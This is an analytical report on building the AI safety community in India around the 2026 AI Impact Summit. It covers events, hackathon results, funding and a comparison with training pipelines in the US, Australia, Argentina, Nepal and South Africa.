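Interest in AI policy grew in early 2026, when New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit. On 4 February, BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work, presented an online event to help people in India's AI safety field coordinate before the summit. The event consisted of short talks and networking for professionals, researchers and organisers, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* (2026). The event page lists 107 people as going.

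Both Ooty organisers went to the summit. They said they were unfamiliar with policy, and they saw a small part of a programme with hundreds of sessions, so their account is only an impression. They liked that entry was free and that the summit accepted late applications. They also learned that officials, charities and teachers worried mainly about job losses, bias and who owns computing power.

But the organisers found the panels vague. Speakers often did not answer questions directly, and some were much more candid about serious risks in private than on stage. None of the sessions the organisers attended covered gradual disempowerment or the concentration of economic power. In a session on teaching, panellists discussed how to ration AI in classrooms. The organisers thought the panel should have asked which skills people would still need. They couldn't tell whether the speakers were under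 pressure to be positive or didn't know how fast AI was advancing.

They preferred AI Safety Connect, a side event on 18 and 19 February with about 250 policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. There they could approach well-known researchers such as Stuart Russell after a session and discuss their work. But they thought a workshop on "red lines", things AI must never do, set too low a standard and barely covered enforcement. Most people in the room already agreed with one another.

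The two organisers also worried that some people in their own community had criticised the summit without considering how the Indian government takes criticism. That is a real problem for a small field that wants officials to listen, though the organisers probably could not have described the panels honestly without running the same risk.

Safety was not a formal track at the summit, so members of the community held a self-funded mixer on 17 February. Pandey, Agarwal and Aditya, who describe the event in *AI safety mixer (AI Impact Summit, India)*, limited it to people with a "demonstrable interest" in the subject. About 80 people registered, and 30 to 40 came. The gap may partly reflect a lack of room, since the venue was too small for everyone and 15 to 20 people were on a waiting list. After a chaotic round of introductions, the hosts set up tables on themes such as threat models and whether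 to pause AI development, and the conversation improved.

The organisers came to think that the community was larger than they had expected but badly connected. People in India were working on AI safety without knowing of one another, and had no obvious place to meet. This seems to contradict the complaint in *Field Notes from India #1* that organisers keep planning meetups for the same people. Both could be right if a small core goes to everything while others work alone. In that case, another open meetup will help only if somebody first finds the people who are missing. The WhatsApp group of about 180 people that formed around the summit is a first step towards connecting the community.

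The organisers also reported a noticeable gender imbalance at the mixer, apparently with more men than women, although attendance at the summit itself was reasonably balanced. They didn't know why and asked readers for ideas. The entry requirement may have contributed, since favouring people already active in a field tends to reproduce any gender imbalance in that field.

### Hackathons, a campus and a paid organiser

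Bengaluru (Bangalore) already had one possible meeting place, a 6,000-square-foot campus with coworking space that Electric Sheep opened in January 2026. Electric Sheep trains people to use AI for social causes, and its *Code for Compassion Campus* lists climate and animal protection as priorities alongside AI safety. The opening event was a hackathon on AI for protecting animals. The organisation planned to give selected teams accommodation, stipends and help finding investors.

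The campus hosted one of two Indian hubs for Apart Research's Global South AI Safety Hackathon, held across Latin America, Africa and Asia on 19–21 June 2026. Teams had 48 hours to write a research report of four to eight pages. Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* invited researchers, engineers, policy specialists and students, and offered $1,000 to the winning team and a chance for the best teams to continue in Apart's fellowship. Secure AI Futures Lab (SAFL) hosted the other hub at IIT Delhi, according to its *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026).

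The hackathon is the only one of these programmes with comparable results, because judges scored all the reports. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* gives the figures for each city. New Delhi produced 21 of the 216 submissions, more than any other hub city, and Bengaluru produced 14. Four of these 35 projects reached the top 20% and none reached the top 10%. Among 35 typical projects, about seven would reach the top 20% and three or four the top 10%. The chance that all 35 would miss the top 10% is only about 2%, so the Indian entries were probably weaker than average by the judges' standards.

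None of the 35 won a prize or an honourable mention. Both Asia-Pacific winners worked outside the hub cities, so an Indian team from elsewhere could still be among them. One weekend is little evidence of how good these people could become, and many may have been new to research. INI's organisers had said that Indians miss opportunities for lack of research training, and the scores are consistent with that view. Mentoring may also have affected the results. The organiser in Bogotá, where four of eleven projects received recognition, believed that no other hub had expert mentors available all weekend. The Bogotá hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per person, while the Indian hubs do not appear to have published their costs.

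SAFL then ran its own, longer competition from August to October on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the *India Agentic AI Security Hackathon* (2026), Secure AI Futures Lab asked for tools to make such agents trustworthy in India's digital public infrastructure. People could take part online or at in-person sessions in Delhi and Bengaluru, and winners would receive computing credits and career mentoring.

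The event page lists 373 people under "Went", but this seems to be the number who registered, because the same website lists 81 for the February mixer, where at most 40 turned up. Even so, 373 is several times the 81 listed for the June hackathon in Bengaluru, perhaps because people could join online over three months, or because a practical Indian problem appeals to engineers who would never attend an EA event. SAFL does not appear to have published the number of submissions or the winners.

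Smaller groups have also formed. Bangalore has reading groups, and one of the Ooty organisers has held an event in Hyderabad. In *SAGA*, Acharya announced a group in Ahmedabad for researchers, builders, investors and policy specialists in the western state of Gujarat.

Aditya Arpitha Prasad now has funding from CEA's Community Building Grants programme to coordinate AI alignment field building in India. CEA's 2026 list of recipients includes AI Safety India, but Prasad's profile gives EA India as the affiliation, so the grant may cover Prasad's post, Raj's organisation or both. A paid coordinator could introduce people who don't know of one another and ask former participants what they did next. The Bogotá organiser, who ran that hub around a full-time job, found that a lack of organisers' time, rather than of talent or money, had held the work back.

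## How India's route into AI safety compares with others

People who finish an Indian course compete for the same fellowships and jobs as everybody else, so it matters what employers are short of. More than ten hiring managers at AI safety research, policy and communications organisations told BlueDot that they mostly wanted people who could lead a piece of work without much supervision and who cared about AI risk. They did not insist on years of AI safety experience, because hardly anybody has it. A record of writing good software at a demanding company, or a few impressive projects, could be enough.

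John Teichman of MATS heard much the same in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops, so organisations hire people who need little help and turn away promising candidates who need some. Because they can tolerate few hiring mistakes, they rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. Interviewees also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it.

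Meanwhile, the supply of junior candidates is large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Research managers, other senior researchers and experienced operations staff are much harder to find. The review relies partly on the MATS and BlueDot interviews, so the three sources are not independent. BlueDot also used its findings to promote its introductory course. But MATS trains junior researchers, so it had no obvious incentive to report that employers will want fewer of them.

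Most Indian programmes serve beginners, so they add people where the field is already crowded. Senior people have to start as beginners, but a fellowship with a 3% acceptance rate would take only three of every 100 typical introductory-course graduates who applied. Organisers could do more about the shortage by recruiting experienced engineers and managers from Indian technology companies, who fit BlueDot's description better than undergraduates do. Organisers could also find beginners real work with a researcher whose recommendation counts abroad.

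### After the introductory course

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, a student group at a technical university in Atlanta, placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time jobs in 2025–26. Khire, yix and colleagues call it an outlier year in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. The group's main offering is an introductory course with readings and discussions, much like the Indian ones. The course received 359 applications over two semesters and accepted about 169. Technical cohorts shrank to about half their starting size, while policy cohorts kept about 85% of their members.

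Georgia Tech's organisers use the course mainly to find a few exceptional people, and then give those people most of their time. Between them, the group's leaders have about four one-to-one meetings a week with newcomers. One student came to dinner, became an organiser within about a week, later completed the Astra Fellowship, and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models. The group also took promising members to Washington and to a research conference in Berkeley. INI's organisers also advise trusting newcomers early, but Georgia Tech's had more places to send them.

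Almost everyone in the group who completed a competitive fellowship had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so some of them might have done so without the group. One former member, though, credits the group with a large part in their move into the field.

Georgia Tech's failures are at least as relevant to India. About 40 people joined self-study cohorts that offered mentoring on request, and only two still work with the group. Organisers mentored six research projects and expect two publishable results, both much later than planned. They then encouraged course graduates to try one- or two-week research sprints and offered to help them find outside mentors, but nobody pursued a project. Most graduates were not yet good enough for the competitive fellowships, and few professors worked on AI safety. The gap after the beginners' course evidently exists at a well-connected American university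 too.

Organisers in Australia designed the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) to fill that gap. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* (2025) describes the first round, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants kept their jobs or studies and met on 14 Saturdays from 9:30 to 5. They worked in pairs through parts of the curriculum from ARENA, an intensive technical course, with help from a remote teaching assistant. They spent the last three weeks on a project. The programme took about 140 hours including weekday study, compared with the 60 to 100 hours AI Safety India planned for its course.

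TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. The finishers guessed, on average, that they would have had a 42% chance of getting through the ARENA material on their own. The deposit may also have helped people finish, and an Indian organiser could copy it with a smaller sum.

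Broeren (2026), in *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes*, reports that the organisers also tracked 15 graduates, 9 of whom had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. If those 15 all came from the 19 finishers, the success rate among all finishers is between 47% (9 of 19), if none of the other four succeeded, and 68% (13 of 19), if all of them did. That is a good result for a part-time course, although the intake included software engineers and academic machine-learning researchers, some of whom might have found a place anyway.

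The round cost A$18,880, which is A$899 per participant and about A$2,100 per known placement. These figures leave out the organisers' time. TARA told a reader that the organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and that the cost would otherwise have been much higher. The venues were also free.

This model may come to India. TARA accepted about 75 people in six Asia-Pacific cities, none of them in India, for its first round of 2026, according to Kyriacos, who helped with the 2025 report. Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad were among twelve candidate cities for the second round, and the organisers would choose from the twelve based on the number and strength of applicants.

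### Building a field far from the employers

Nepal is the nearest comparison in distance and income. EA Kathmandu University (2022), the country's first EA group, held a 90-minute introduction to EA in June 2022 with a small grant from CEA. The organisers invited 46 of the 82 interested students at random and kept non-participants as a control group, an unusually rigorous design for a student club. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether the event changed what people knew or planned. But the organisers published only the attendees' ratings, including a net promoter score (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics) of 50% for recommending EA to a friend.

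The organisers used both English and Nepali, and found that students related more easily to urgent local problems than to long-term ones. They reported no career changes, which is unsurprising after only a few months.

A dedicated route into AI safety is only now starting in Nepal. More than 70 people applied within a week for AI Safety Nepal's first event in 2026. The group then planned a five-week in-person course, followed by three months of mentoring for the three to five best projects. It budgeted about $11,000 and was still $8,118 short of its funding goal. As in India, organisers have found interested people faster than funding for the later steps.

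BAISH, an AI safety hub founded in Buenos Aires in 2024, has got further, although its WhatsApp group, with more than 250 people, is smaller than EA India's. In *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, a 2026 funding appeal, BAISH's organisers say they were "instrumental" in placing five members, including directors, in full-time AI safety roles. They also helped 20 members into outside fellowships and training programmes. By then, more than 80 people had taken their courses.

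BAISH's community also started AISAR, a part-time research programme for advanced students. It had 6 scholars in its first round and planned 15 for the next. BAISH advertises a stipend of $600 a month plus a computing budget. Scholars can do mentored research without leaving Argentina or giving up their degrees, while few beginners in India can do such research in their own country.

The hub depends on 16 volunteers with limited hours, and its directors have donated money to pay for part-time help. It wanted $27,000 to employ a full-time community lead and a part-time operations lead for six months. Its members also have few places to work nearby. *Latin America in Search of Its Stake in AI Safety* finds no university lab in the region devoted to technical alignment, and concludes that the pipeline still mostly "feeds people outward". Two of the region's best-known programmes, Condor Camp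 and a fellowship in Mexico City, have already closed.

Organisers in Cape Town brought the mentors to the fellows, at a much higher cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten people finished a three-month research fellowship there in April 2026, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. The organisers accepted about 1% of applicants, and the fellows came from several countries, including India. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow. The fellowship was partly intended for people who face restrictive visa rules, which makes the model attractive for India, but an Indian version with ten fellows would cost roughly $205,000 at that rate.

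### Which differences are real

The table sets four of these cases beside India.

| Route | Who enters | Time and money | Mentors | Local jobs or a move | Recorded placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Mostly beginners, plus a few selected fellows | Free online courses of 8–10 weeks; funded fellowships of 2–6 months | Scarce; fellowships used outside labs | Few local jobs; known placement partners abroad | No published count |
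| Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative | Students and some non-students | Part-time course | Organisers and some professors | Often another US city | 15+ fellowships and jobs in a year |
| TARA | Engineers, students, researchers | About 140 hours; refundable A$150 | Remote teaching assistant | No move for training | 9 of 15 tracked graduates |
| BAISH | Newcomers; advanced students for AISAR | Part-time; AISAR pays $600 a month | Mentors within AISAR | No permanent local lab | 5 jobs; 20 people in fellowships or training |
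| EA Kathmandu University | Mostly first- and second-year students | One 90-minute event | Student organisers and an alumnus | Not reported | None reported |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable because the organisers counted different things. Georgia Tech's total includes both fellowships and jobs. BAISH's includes its own directors, and eight of its 20 training places were at ML4Good, a short training camp. Everything BAISH lists adds up to more than Georgia Tech's total, but it covers about two years instead of one. Placement rates are also uncertain. Fifteen placements from 169 accepted applicants would be 9%, but some of the people placed may have joined the group in earlier years. TARA's figure is the most informative because its organisers report how many people they tracked.

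India has no total mostly because of a lack of follow-up, so nobody can tell whether Indian fellows did better or worse than TARA's graduates. Reporting is thin elsewhere too. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the ILINA Program's request for $12,000 stipends, cites a "creditable record" of helping Africans into the field but gives no numbers. Groups with good results are more likely to write them up, so the published cases probably make other regions look better than they are.

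Some differences between the groups don't depend on which of them tracked outcomes. Georgia Tech's members can meet researchers and policy staff without leaving the country, and the group's professors gave it a free room and a route to new research projects. Indian beginners have fewer such people within reach, which matters a lot when employers rely on personal recommendations. The Argentine results suggest that a volunteer group in a middle-income country can partly make up for this by steering people into programmes elsewhere. BAISH's organisers know where their members went, so they may simply have paid more attention to members' next steps than organisers who mostly run events.

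### The obstacles newcomers share

Experienced professionals can also find it hard to enter AI safety, even though they are closer to what employers want. In interviews published in 2026, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as technology, policy and law, described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Seven people trying to enter the field had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable.

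The interviewers found most of these people through an earlier article on the same subject, and did not separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. Frustrated people may have been more likely to respond. Employers also had complaints. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

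*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships designed for entry-level people don't serve mid-career people well. It suggests that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could teach them enough about AI safety, followed by grants and help finding co-founders. This would be cheap to try in Bangalore. It seems more promising for engineers than for people who want to run programmes because, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, running programmes depends on contacts and on knowledge that reading groups can't supply.

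Much of what INI's organisers report from India is therefore common to newcomers in general. Candidates elsewhere also wait months for feedback, struggle to find mentors and don't know what employers are looking for. Money is a problem elsewhere too. Some interviewees could afford the change but knew others who could not. Condor Camp surveyed participants before and after a camp for 24 people in South Africa in November 2024. The number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 to 8, while the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. Learning more about the field apparently made the financial problem clearer. A good introductory course in India would probably have the same effect, particularly on students who expect to support their parents.

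Distance sets Indians apart from newcomers in the United States or Britain more than any other obstacle does. For them, an in-person work test lasting several days also requires a visa and time off. Employers often look for familiarity with the community, which people gain at events held mostly far from India. One reader of the hiring review complained that discussions of talent are usually about people in the United States and Europe, and that the few openings for everyone else are technical. Policy jobs are the most restricted, because they often require living in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. Training can't remove a citizenship requirement, so policy graduates of an Indian course will mostly need jobs in India.
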